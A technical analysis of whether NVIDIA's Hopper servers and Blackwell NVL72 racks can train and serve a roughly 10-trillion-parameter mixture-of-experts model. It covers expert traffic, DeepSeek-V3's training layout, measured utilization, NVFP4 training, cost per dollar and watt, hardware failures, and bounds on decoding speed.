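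Real chips run below peak speed, and attention layers add arithmetic that can overlap with the traffic, so the measured gap is smaller. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that, with 4,096 tokens, spreading 256 experts over 64 GPUs instead of 8 raised the dispatch time from 391 to 675 microseconds on GB200 and from 661 to 4,626 microseconds on H100s. Before further tuning, expert traffic took about 20 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time inside a GB200 rack and 40 to 60 percent across H100 servers.

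Developers also had to rewrite their software to benefit. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that in nearly half of the configurations tested on NVL72 racks, a simple baseline built from standard parts beat every specialized system, most of which dated from the era of small domains. In those specialized systems, the sending chip pushes tokens to their destination and then signals that they have arrived. Inside a rack, a chip can fetch tokens directly from another chip's memory, which nearly eliminates the signaling. With that change, going from 4 GPUs to 64 raised the dispatch time by only a third.

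### How DeepSeek trained on Hopper

DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest evidence that Hopper could train large MoE models despite these ratios. DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA slowed to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that an H800 can send 200 gigabytes per second over NVLink, less than half of an H100's 450, and manages about 160 in practice.

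The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a layout that has 16 pipeline stages and spreads each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Sending data to and from the experts took about as long as the arithmetic, so without countermeasures the chips would have been idle around half the time.

DeepSeek's most consequential countermeasure changed the model itself. It divided the 256 experts into eight groups of 32, put one group on each server, and allowed each token to visit experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once for each server it visits, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs. If the router chose experts at random, a token's eight experts would sit on about 5.3 servers on average, so the limit removes at least a quarter of the slow traffic. The drawback is that the arrangement of the servers partly determines which experts can work on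 the same token. DeepSeek calculated that under this limit it could raise the number of experts per token from 8 to at most 13 without more communication.

The other measures took effort and computing power. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that overlaps one batch's communication with another's arithmetic, which requires keeping two copies of the parameters in memory. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of each GPU's processing units for handling traffic, which NVIDIA later estimated makes matrix multiplication about 20 percent less efficient. It sent tokens to their experts in FP8 to halve that part of the traffic, and avoided tensor parallelism during training because the weakened NVLink made it inefficient.

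DeepSeek seems to have limited routing because of the hardware. It removed the limit in the next generation, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) mentions a redesigned parallelism strategy that keeps training efficient without it.

Other developers kept expert groups small. *Dion3* (2026), a paper about optimizers, describes the training of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 1.1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, on 2,048 H100s. Moonshot spread each layer's experts over 16 GPUs (two servers) and used 16 pipeline stages. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) covers a run of about 73 days on up to 1,536 H200s, with expert groups of 8 GPUs. Switching to that layout raised the speed per GPU by 174 percent on a cluster with a constrained network. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach on eight-GPU Blackwell servers, where Trinity Large trained on 2,048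 B300s with its experts confined to one server.

Confining experts to one server stops working somewhere below 10 trillion parameters. If the example model had 100 equal layers, each would hold 100 billion parameters. The working weights and gradients of one layer would take 0.6 terabytes, nearly all of an H100 server's 0.64, before counting activations or optimizer values. A developer using Hopper servers would therefore have to spread each layer over several servers and send expert traffic over the slow network, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, whose layers are about a ninth as large. A GB200 rack has room for several of the example's layers.

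Wider experts would make this tolerable. With an inner layer of 10,240 numbers, the size in NVIDIA's 2-trillion-parameter model, the formula above gives a ratio of 1.7 on H100 servers, about the same as a GB200 rack achieves with Qwen3's narrow experts. But for the same number of active parameters, each token would use fewer experts, and much recent MoE research favors many small ones. Hopper could probably have trained a 10-trillion-parameter model, but the developer would have had to choose the size of the experts to suit the network and accept somewhat slower training.

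### Generalized Tensor Parallelism

Even a GB300 rack holds only a fraction of the memory the example needs for training, so some traffic has to leave the rack. One option is to pipeline from rack to rack. Another is fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores a piece of every weight matrix and collects the missing pieces from other chips just before it uses the matrix.

Collecting weights creates a lot of traffic, but chips can do it early because the weights they will need next are known in advance. They cannot request a token's data early, because the previous layer has to produce it first.

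Existing software usually schedules the collection one block at a time, where a block is an attention layer and the MoE layer after it. The first multiplication in the block then waits for all of the block's weights, and all of them occupy memory at once. Generalized Tensor Parallelism, which NVIDIA released in November 2026 as part of its open-source Megatron software, schedules each matrix multiplication separately:

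- A multiplication waits only for its own weights.
- Ordinary weights stay within one rack, where collecting them is fast, so each chip requests them one multiplication ahead. Expert weights come from other racks, so it requests them a full MoE block ahead.
- All the expert weights that a chip needs for one multiplication travel together, which avoids the overhead of many small transfers.

Fan and colleagues tested these rules on a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Dropping any one rule reduced training speed by 8 to 16 percent, and dropping all three reduced it by 20 percent.

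The paper's largest test used the 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300s. Each group of GPUs that exchanged tokens used 64 of the 72 GPUs in a single rack. Eight racks held one complete set of expert weights, so the cluster trained 24 copies in parallel, with no pipeline. The cluster reached 13.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Tripling the number of GPUs from 4,096 lowered the speed per GPU by less than 2 percent when each GPU processed the same amount of text. Doubling the number from 6,144 while keeping the total batch the same slowed each GPU by 8 percent.

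The new scheme was 27 to 31 percent faster than a tuned pipeline layout on the shortened DeepSeek model with 256 to 1,024 GPUs, but it used 29 to 48 percent more memory. Much of the gain came from the pipeline's uneven stages, the last of which had 20 percent more work than average. With larger batches, which keep a pipeline full for longer, the new scheme's speed advantage fell from 26 percent to 16 percent. Pipelines therefore remain a reasonable choice for developers who train with very large batches.

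The 12,288-GPU run measured speed and did not produce a finished model, so the evidence that the method trains models correctly comes from smaller models. Over a trillion tokens, a 32-billion-parameter model matched the loss of a conventional run to within 0.2 percent on average, and NVIDIA reports matching results for internal models of 100 and 500 billion parameters.

We can estimate the traffic between racks for a 10-trillion-parameter model from NVIDIA's 2-trillion-parameter run. If we treat all parameters as expert weights, each GPU in that run collects about 27 gigabytes in the forward pass and 27 in the backward pass, then sends back about 55 gigabytes of gradients. At 100 gigabytes per second, this takes 1.1 seconds of a step that lasted 5.1 seconds on 512 GPUs. The 10-trillion-parameter model would need about 6 seconds of transfers per step. It has ten times as many active parameters,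 so its arithmetic would take about 60 seconds for the same number of tokens per GPU, and the transfers should be easier to overlap with the arithmetic than in NVIDIA's run. On GB200 racks, which have half the scale-out speed, the transfers would take 12 seconds.

Transfers would take longer relative to arithmetic in a sparser model. With V4-Pro's sparsity, a 10-trillion-parameter model would still need 6 seconds of transfers on GB300 racks, but its arithmetic would take only about 14 seconds. Its developer could process more tokens per GPU, which adds arithmetic but no weight traffic, until activations filled the memory.

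## Checking how fast the racks train in practice

No chip trains a model at its peak speed, so the condition for pretraining includes a utilization factor, which the forecaster has to choose. NVIDIA's results for DeepSeek-V3 are the obvious source for this number, but they differ by a factor of 2.7 on Blackwell racks alone.

| System and publication date | GPUs | Format | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of FP8 peak |
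|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, March 2026 | 1,024 | FP8 | 368 | 19% |
| GB200, "earlier" result quoted in July 2026 | not stated | not stated | 606 | 12% |
| GB200, March 2026 | 256 | BF16 | 857 | 17% |
| GB200, March 2026 | 256 | FP8 | 1,048 | 21% |
| GB300, March 2026 | 256 | FP8 | 1,233 | 25% |
| GB300, July 2026 | 256 | not stated | 1,648 | 33% |

The March figures come from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, and the other two from an NVIDIA announcement. BF16 stores each number in two bytes. The last column gives each result as a percentage of the chip's dense FP8 peak (1,979 TFLOP/s for an H100 and 5,000 for either Blackwell chip), whatever format the run used, so that the rows are comparable.

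### Why the results disagree

Much of the spread comes from the choice of baseline. In its July announcement, NVIDIA compared 1,648 with 606 and described the gain as roughly threefold in one generation. Four months earlier, it had published 1,048 for GB200, and the gain over that figure is 1.6x.

Most of the rest is software. NVIDIA says that GB300's speed on this model rose 1.5x in six months with no change in hardware, which would put it at about 1,100 TFLOP/s at the start of 2026. In June, NVIDIA listed some of the changes and their gains: more than 8 percent from fusing small operations, 5 percent from faster routing, 8 percent from better overlap of expert traffic with arithmetic, and 4 percent from evenly loaded pipeline stages. Together these come to about 27 percent. JAX, Google's training framework, sped up nearly tenfold in six months to reach 1,025 TFLOP/s, so it must have started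 much slower, at around 2 percent of peak.

The racks needed this work because they moved the bottleneck to the CPUs. Once expert traffic stayed inside a GB200 rack, the Megatron Core engineers found that the CPUs could not launch thousands of small operations quickly enough to keep the GPUs busy.

Cluster size matters less at this scale, since NVIDIA lost only 1.5 percent of its speed per GPU when it went from 256 to 1,024 GB300s. Number format is harder to judge because NVIDIA does not say which one the July record used. If the run used NVFP4, its 1,648 TFLOP/s is only 11 percent of the chip's FP4 peak of 15,000. Assuming 25 percent utilization of that peak would give 3,750 TFLOP/s, more than twice the record.

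Two features of the March tests slightly inflate their utilization figures. The engineers forced the router to send equal numbers of tokens to every expert, which a real router does not do. They also counted about 261 billion FLOP per token (the speed divided by the token rate), while the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter gives 222 billion. The difference probably comes from attention and an extra module that predicts further tokens. Under the rule of 6, the utilization figures would be about 15 percent lower.

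### What MLPerf adds

In MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, entrants are timed on how long they take to train the same model to a fixed quality. NVIDIA reports that, on Llama 3.1 405B, GB200 racks were up to 3.2 times as fast as Hopper with the same number of GPUs, and that 512 GB300s were up to 4.2 times as fast. The Hopper entry used FP8 and the Blackwell entries used NVFP4.

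Converting these ratios into shares of peak requires a Hopper baseline. Patel and Nishball (2025) measured about 43 percent of FP8 peak for this model on 576 to 2,304 H100s in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*. If the Hopper MLPerf entry ran at a similar rate, GB200 reached about 2,700 TFLOP/s (27 percent of its FP4 peak) and GB300 about 3,600 (24 percent). Llama's large matrices suit the chips far better than an MoE model's small experts. NVIDIA's engineers found that matrix multiplication takes about 70 percent of the running time for Llama 405B and under 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

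MLCommons (2026) added a DeepSeek-V3 test in June, and NVIDIA's partners finished it in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. In November, NVIDIA (2026) finished it in 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GB300s. Google took 31.96 minutes on 256, apparently on the same test. The two smaller clusters each used about 8,200 GPU-minutes and the largest used 16,500. Each GPU in the largest cluster did about half as much useful work per minute, partly because its software was five months older and partly because the job was too small to keep 8,192 GPUs busy. If the 1,024-GPU run was about as fast per GPU as the July record, the largest cluster ran at around 800 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 16 percent of FP8 peak.

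At the July speed, 8,200 GPU-minutes is enough to process about 3 billion tokens, while pretraining a large model takes 20 trillion or more. A test this short is barely affected by the problems that make a long run difficult, such as hardware failures, time spent writing checkpoints (saved copies of the training state), and training that becomes unstable after weeks. MLPerf provides common rules and a quality target, which NVIDIA's own speed tests lack, but most of the Blackwell entries come from NVIDIA or companies that sell access to its chips.

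Patel and Nishball compare one of their benchmarks with a real training run. Llama 3.1 405B reached 54 percent of peak BF16 throughput in their tests, while Meta reported 41 percent when it trained the model on 16,000 H100s with a similar layout. Meta's run was about a quarter slower, partly because it used older software.

### A utilization figure to use

For an MoE model on Blackwell, 20 percent of FP8 peak, or 1,000 TFLOP/s per GPU, is a defensible central figure. The March results give 18 to 21 percent after correction for their FLOP-counting method. NVIDIA's Generalized Tensor Parallelism test of a 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300s, a cluster much closer to frontier size, works out to about 1,060 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 21 percent.

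The July record, corrected in the same way, gives 28 percent, a reasonable upper estimate for a run that starts in late 2026 on well-tuned software. For a run that started in 2025, 12 percent may be more accurate. On H100s the corrected figure is 16 percent, or about 315 TFLOP/s. For a dense model on H100s, roughly 40 percent would be reasonable.

Going by arithmetic alone, the example model should do no worse than DeepSeek-V3, since it has 35 times as many active parameters and can use wider experts. But nobody has published a speed test at 10 trillion parameters, so the estimate does not assume that it does better.

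### Training in four bits

Blackwell's highest peak speeds are in FP4, which a developer can use for pretraining only if the model still learns properly. An FP4 number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. NVFP4 makes the format usable by adding a shared scale for each block of 16 numbers and a 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.030. The chip sets the block's scale to 0.005, so that the largest number becomes 6. Another number, 0.012, becomes 2.4, rounds to 2 and becomes 0.010 when scaled back. A third, 0.001, becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Rounding barely changes the largest number in each block, but it can cause large relative errors in the small ones.

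In training, these errors can build up over trillions of tokens. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes NVIDIA's countermeasures:

- About 15 percent of the layers, mostly the last ones, stay in a higher-precision format.
- A random transformation spreads unusually large values over many numbers before rounding, so that one outlier does not flatten the rest of its block.
- Weights use scales shared across 16 × 16 squares, which gives the forward and backward passes the same rounded weights.
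- Gradients round up or down at random, with odds that make the errors cancel on average.

The master weights and optimizer values stay in 32 bits, so NVFP4 barely reduces the 120 terabytes they take up for the example model. It mainly saves activation memory and time.

To test the recipe, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once in NVFP4. The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent higher. The two models scored almost the same on a hard general-knowledge test (62.58 percent for NVFP4 and 62.62 for FP8). The NVFP4 model scored lower on coding (56.7 against 59.5 percent), but NVIDIA suspects this is noise in the tests.

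NVIDIA then trained a larger model, Nemotron 3 Super, in NVFP4 for all 25 trillion tokens. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), switching a copy to FP8 late in training improved its loss but not its performance on tasks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest model, which has 550 billion total and 55 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. At three points in the run, engineers branched off a copy, switched it to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The copies' loss differed from the main run's by less than 0.4 percent on average. The run became unstable at one stage, but a BF16 copy diverged in the same way, so the format was probably not the cause.

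This test is weaker than the one on the smaller model because each BF16 copy started from weights already trained in NVFP4. Nobody trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in BF16 from scratch for comparison.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared recipes on an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter MoE model over a trillion tokens. Their best recipe ended with a loss gap of just under 1.2 percent on the dense model and 0.81 percent on the MoE model. With every layer of the dense model in NVFP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. They also found that weaker recipes often look better at first, and that the ranking does not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Short trials can therefore reveal a recipe that fails outright, but not one that slightly reduces quality.

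The evidence suggests that NVFP4 pretraining works at 550 billion parameters with a small loss penalty. All of the evidence comes from NVIDIA, in the last case with academic and industry partners. A 10-trillion-parameter run in NVFP4 would have 18 times as many total parameters, so a cautious developer might choose FP8 instead.

### How much comes from the chip, the format and the rack

Comparing measured gains with the ratio of peak speeds gives a rough division of credit.

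| Comparison with Hopper | Formats | Measured gain | Ratio of peak speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB200 | FP8 on both | about 2.3x | 2.5x |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB200 | NVFP4 against FP8 | 3.2x | 5.1x |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB300 | NVFP4 against FP8 | 4.2x | 7.6x |
| Qwen3-235B, GB200 | BF16 on both | 2.3x | 2.5x |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | FP8 on both | 2.8x | 2.5x |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | FP8 on both | 3.4x | 2.5x |

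The first row is an inference. NVIDIA reports that moving GB200 from FP8 to NVFP4 raised its speed on Llama by up to 1.4x. Dividing the total 3.2x speedup by 1.4 leaves 2.3x for the faster chip, which implies that none of the speedup on this dense model comes from the rack.

MoE models probably gain less from NVFP4. Going from BF16 to FP8 doubles a GB200's peak speed, but it raised the measured speed on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B by only 22 percent. If matrix multiplication accounts for half of the training time in FP8, switching to NVFP4 could speed up training by at most 1.3x on a GB200 and 1.5x on a GB300, even if every layer used it. The benefit also doesn't depend on the rack, since NVIDIA's *Stage 0* says that Nemotron 3 Super trained in NVFP4 on B200 GPUs.

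A speedup from the rack itself shows up only with DeepSeek-V3, where GB200 gained about 13 percent more than its peak speed would predict. The Qwen3 comparison, which used 256 GPUs and the same format on both sides, shows no such gain. These effects are small for a network that is 16 times as fast for expert traffic, because software on the H100s sends most of that traffic while the GPUs are computing. To do this, the H100 run needed extra memory, a longer pipeline and more recomputation.

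So for pretraining at DeepSeek-V3's size, a GB200 is about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as an H100, and the rack mainly saves the developer some engineering work. The gap may be wider at 10 trillion parameters, where a single layer no longer fits in an H100 server and it becomes harder to overlap communication with computation. NVIDIA advertised that GB200 would train four times as fast as H100. GB300 has reached that speedup in these tests, but GB200 has not.

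### Gains per dollar and per watt

Patel and Nishball put a typical large cloud company's capital cost, including networking and storage, at $250,000 for an H100 server and $3.9 million for a GB200 rack, or about $31,000 and $54,000 per GPU. After adding power and other operating costs, they estimate that a GB200 GPU costs 1.6 times as much to own as an H100, so it has to train at least 1.6 times as fast to pay off. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* still shows the same ratio in July 2026, at $1.86 per hour for the GB200 and $1.17 for the H100.

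| GB200 against H100, DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 | Gain |
|---|---|
| Per chip | 2.8x |
| Per dollar of ownership cost | 1.8x |
| Per watt of chip power (1,200 W against 700 W) | 1.7x |

NVIDIA estimates almost 2x the performance per dollar for Llama, based on rental prices and NVFP4, but MLCommons did not verify this. At the "earlier" speed of 606 TFLOP/s, a GB200 was only 1.65 times as fast as the H100 in the March tests, barely above break-even. A developer that already had Hopper clusters therefore had little reason to rush its pretraining onto the new racks in 2025.

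The gain per dollar also shrinks if some of the rack's GPUs sit idle. NVIDIA's large MoE layouts use 64 of the 72 GPUs, so a developer that pays for all 72 and leaves the other eight idle gets 1.6x instead of 1.8x.

The figure per watt probably understates Blackwell's advantage, because it counts only the GPU's own power. Patel and Nishball's cost and energy figures for H100s imply about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU at the electricity meter, 2.6 times the chip's own power. A GB200 rack draws about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, or 1.4 times the chip's power, not counting cooling and the network between racks.

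Pretraining the example model on 25 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the corrected March speeds and the July prices, that costs roughly $200 million on H100s and $110 million on GB200s, not counting failures, staff or the experiments before the final run.

### What fails, and what a failure costs

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that no one had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks. They blamed immature software and unreliable hardware. The copper cabling at the back of the rack was the weak point and kept causing trouble even after long testing. Operators also complained about poor tools for locating faults. The cabling connects 72 GPUs in one fast network, but it is also another part that can break, and a fault there can affect far more GPUs than a fault in an 8-GPU server.

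There is little public data on failures in the racks themselves. The closest substitute is *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026), which covers 504 B200 GPUs in 8-GPU servers training a 102-billion-parameter model. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days. Five were NVLink errors, the largest identifiable group, and the others included memory errors, GPUs that dropped out and machines that stopped responding. NVLink errors made up only 1.7 percent of failures in an earlier survey of ByteDance's clusters, but 17 failures are too few to prove that Blackwell is worse.

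Training is synchronous, so every GPU waits for the slowest one, and a single failure usually stops the whole job. A component that slows down without failing can be worse because it raises no alarm. When Lablup's operators left servers out of jobs, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the exclusions, and two of those three were repeatedly excluded for running slowly.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. At Lablup's rate, a 50,000-GPU cluster would have about 31 failures a day. At the rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, it would have about 24. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a lower rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that would mean about 14 a day on 50,000 GPUs.

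That job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training, so it lost at most 8 minutes to each interruption. Lablup's median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did. Downtime that long is tolerable on a small cluster but not on one that fails 14 times a day.

Restarting also takes longer as the model grows. Lablup's storage delivered about 150 gigabytes per second on average during restarts, and at that rate, loading the example model's master weights and optimizer values would take 13 minutes. Ten lost minutes on 50,000 GB200s cost about $15,000 at SemiAnalysis' prices. A developer training a model of this size needs faster storage or a way to replace a failed machine without reloading everything.

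If the loss per interruption stays the same, goodput on 50,000 GPUs would be about 92 to 95 percent. Because the hardware in the racks is less proven, 90 percent is a prudent assumption for a run in 2026, and a run in 2025 could easily have done worse.

At 1,000 TFLOP/s per GPU and 90 percent goodput, 50,000 Blackwell GPUs (about 700 racks) would pretrain the example model on 25 trillion tokens in about 50 days, or 36 days at the corrected July speed. The same number of H100s at the same goodput would need about 160 days.

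## Checking whether the model can be run: reasoning, reinforcement learning and serving

A developer that can pretrain the example model in 50 days may still be unable to run it at a useful speed. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens together and the delay for any single token matters little. When generating text, the model has to finish each token before it starts the next. Adding chips lets it serve more people at once but speeds up each answer much less.

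Speed matters most for long outputs. A model that reasons for 100,000 tokens before it replies takes 21 minutes at 80 tokens per second. At 6 tokens per second, the rate worked out earlier for the example on eight H100 servers, it takes more than four and a half hours. The same delay slows RL. A developer can run thousands of attempts side by side, but the model usually learns from an attempt only after that attempt ends. If RL took 1,000 rounds of such attempts, one after another, it would last about two weeks at 80 tokens per second and more than six months at 6. Developers can overlap the rounds, but then the model learns from attempts made by an older version of itself.

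### What the chips read for each token

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, works through an example of running Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, on a GB200 rack. Running a model has two stages. The chips first process the whole prompt at once (prefill), then write the answer one token at a time (decoding).

The KV cache connects the two stages. An attention layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. For every earlier token it uses a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. Prefill computes the keys and values for the prompt and stores them in HBM. Each decoding step reads them and adds a key and value for the newest token. Without the cache, the chips would process the entire text again for every new token.

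At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K2.6's weights take 500 gigabytes, which a GB200 rack reads in about 0.9 milliseconds. In prefill, the rack reads them once for thousands of prompt tokens, and the arithmetic takes far longer than the reading. In decoding, it reads them again at every step, which produces only one new token per user. The operator can spread this reading time across many users by serving them together, since one pass over the weights can produce a token for each of them.

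Users cannot share a cache in the same way, since each has a different conversation. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache to about 35 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs 280 megabytes and one of 128,000 tokens needs 4.5 gigabytes. The rack would spend as long reading caches as reading weights with about 1,800 users at 8,000 tokens each, or only about 110 users at 128,000 tokens each.

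Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that agents working over many turns with long contexts dominate the traffic of deployed models. In their benchmark for such work, more than 95 percent of input tokens are already in the cache. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* replays recorded coding sessions that grow beyond 100,000 tokens. Reusing the cache saves nearly all of the prefill arithmetic, but the chips still have to store the cache and read it at every step.

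The example model would need a larger cache than Kimi. Cache per token depends on the model's width and number of layers, which grow more slowly than its active parameters. If the cache grows with the square root of active parameters, the example, which has 40 times as many as Kimi, needs about 6 times as much cache per token. That is roughly 220 kilobytes, or 29 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. A GB200 rack that holds the weights in NVFP4 has room for about 290 of these conversations.

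Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the weights must be read per token. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match what it would have generated. Epoch AI estimates that the best current methods speed up decoding by about 3x, so each reading of the weights yields about three tokens instead of one.

### A bound on the number of parameters

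These mechanics give an upper limit on the size of model that a machine can run at a given speed. The limit assumes that each layer stays inside one scale-up domain, that a pipeline connects several domains if needed, and that weights and caches each fill half of the HBM.

1. At 80 tokens per second, a user receives a token every 12.5 milliseconds. With three tokens per pass, a pass may take 37.5 milliseconds.
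2. Let t be the time a domain takes to read all of its HBM. Reading the weights then takes t/2 in each domain.
3. To keep all N domains in the pipeline busy, the operator divides the users into N groups, with one group in each domain at any moment. A domain reads only the caches of the group that is passing through, which takes t/2 divided by N.
4. A pass visits N domains, so it takes N × (t/2 + t/2N), or (N + 1) × t/2.

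The pipeline is fast enough if

(N + 1) × t/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds,

and the largest model it can run has

total parameters = N × half the HBM of one domain ÷ bytes per parameter.

For GB200, t is about 23 milliseconds. A pass takes 35 milliseconds on two racks and 47 on three, so the limit is two racks. Half of their combined memory, 13.4 terabytes, holds 27 trillion parameters at half a byte each. The table gives the same calculation for the other systems, for half the speed, and for weights in FP8.

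| System | Time to read all HBM | Domains at 80 tokens/s | NVFP4 | FP8 | Domains at 40 tokens/s | NVFP4 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 24 ms | 2 | 1.3T | 0.6T | 5 | 3.2T | 1.6T |
| H200 server | 29 ms | 1 | 1.1T | 0.6T | 4 | 4.5T | 2.3T |
| B200 server | 23 ms | 2 | 2.9T | 1.4T | 5 | 7.2T | 3.6T |
| GB200 NVL72 | 23 ms | 2 | 27T | 13T | 5 | 67T | 34T |
| GB300 NVL72 | 35 ms | 1 | 20T | 10T | 3 | 60T | 30T |

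NVFP4's scaling factors would lower each of the NVFP4 figures by about a ninth.

Pope's rounder figure of 20 milliseconds for the H100 would give the same result at 80 tokens per second, because both figures allow two servers. At 40 tokens per second, it would allow six servers instead of five and raise the bound from 3.2 to 3.8 trillion.

The example model is far above any bound for 8-chip servers at 80 tokens per second and well below the NVFP4 bounds for both racks. In FP8, it fits on GB200 but only barely on GB300.

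### Why GB300 scores below GB200

The bound is lower for GB300, even though the rack has 50 percent more memory, because it has no extra bandwidth and so takes longer to read half of a full rack. A second GB300 rack would bring the pass to 52 milliseconds, well over the limit.

Two GB300 racks could still run a 27-trillion-parameter model as fast as two GB200 racks by holding the same data and leaving the extra memory empty. GB300's bound is lower because it assumes that the operator fills and reads all the memory. The H200's bound of 1.1 trillion parameters is slightly below the H100's 1.3 trillion for the same reason.

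Bandwidth alone gives a steadier comparison. The time a pass spends reading weights equals their total size divided by the bandwidth of one domain, however many domains the pipeline has. At 80 tokens per second with a threefold gain from speculative decoding, each pass can take 37.5 milliseconds. In that time, a GB200 or GB300 rack can read 21.6 terabytes, or 43 trillion parameters in NVFP4, if it reads no cache. The equivalent is 2.0 trillion for an H100 server, 2.9 trillion for an H200 server and 4.8 trillion for a B200 server. No pipeline arrangement can exceed these ceilings under those conditions. By either method, 72-chip racks can serve models roughly 15 to 20 times as large as 8-chip Hopper servers can, and this ratio is more reliable than any single entry in the table.

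Benchmarks also show that the extra memory does not make GB300 faster for each user. On GLM 5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model, SemiAnalysis measured 9,530 tokens per second per GB200 chip and 8,232 per GB300 chip when each user received 187 tokens per second. At 240 tokens per second per user, the two chips were within 3 percent of each other. The memory helps when conversations are long. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026), which repeats NVIDIA's claims, reports that GB300's cost per token is up to 1.5 times lower than GB200's for prompts of 128,000 tokens.

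### From peak bandwidth to real speed

The bound assumes that chips read memory at their full rated speed and that nothing else takes time. Epoch AI fitted its own model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6, and found that the chips achieved about 30 percent of peak memory bandwidth and that each step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. The 30 percent also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to each other, which the fitted model does not treat separately.

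At that efficiency, the largest models in the 80-token column would run at only 24 to 29 tokens per second. The next table applies the same correction to the example model in NVFP4. It assumes that speculative decoding triples the speed and that active caches fill all the memory not used by the weights.

| Hardware for the example model | Time per pass at peak bandwidth | Tokens/s at peak bandwidth | Tokens/s at Epoch's fitted efficiency |
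|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100 servers | 203 ms | 15 | 4 |
| 7 B200 servers | 90 ms | 33 | 10 |
| 1 GB200 rack | 23 ms | 129 | 36 |
| 1 GB300 rack | 35 ms | 86 | 25 |

A GB300 rack serving as many users as the GB200 rack would also give each user 36 tokens per second. With its memory full, the GB300 rack serves about 80 percent more users, but each gets fewer tokens per second.

Spot checks by Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 running at 30 to 35 tokens per second, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. One GB200 rack can therefore run the example at about the speed customers already accept, with little to spare. To run it faster, an operator would have to serve fewer users or limit conversations to shorter lengths.

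The correction is uncertain because most of the runs behind it used far fewer than 72 chips and a model a tenth of the example's size. Fixed overheads should matter less when each pass reads ten times as many weights, so the rack may do better than 36. Software also changes quickly. NVIDIA told IT-Online that updates to one of its serving libraries had made GB200 up to five times as fast on low-latency work in four months.

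### What a token costs

The same assumptions give a rough cost per token. With about 290 conversations of 128,000 tokens at 36 tokens per second each, a GB200 rack generates about 10,700 tokens per second. At SemiAnalysis' July 2026 cost of $1.86 per GPU-hour, that is about $3.50 per million output tokens. The 16 H100 servers could hold about 180 such conversations and would generate about 790 tokens per second, at about $53 per million.

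Kimi K2.6 sells for $4 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 for about $30. At GPT-5.5's price, a developer could run the example model at a profit on GB200 racks but would lose money on every answer on H100 pipelines.

Processing prompts is about three times cheaper on the GB200 rack than on H100, a much smaller gap than the fifteenfold one for generating output, because arithmetic determines the cost of prompts. Each uncached prompt token takes 2.6 trillion FLOP. At the 65 percent arithmetic efficiency that Epoch fitted, a million such tokens cost about $0.21 on GB200 and $0.65 on H100.

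### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 may have been too large for the machines available when OpenAI released it in February 2025, but this is an inference because its size is unknown. A three-month training run on 100,000 H100s, which is plausible for that generation, would justify a model of about 7 trillion total parameters at a sparsity of 8x. That model's weights would take 3.6 terabytes in NVFP4.

GB200 racks were not yet available in quantity. Five B200 servers could have held such a model with room for caches. A pass through them would have taken 68 milliseconds at peak bandwidth, for at most 44 tokens per second. Twelve H100 servers would have reached at most 19 tokens per second. At Epoch's efficiency, these speeds fall to about 13 and 6.

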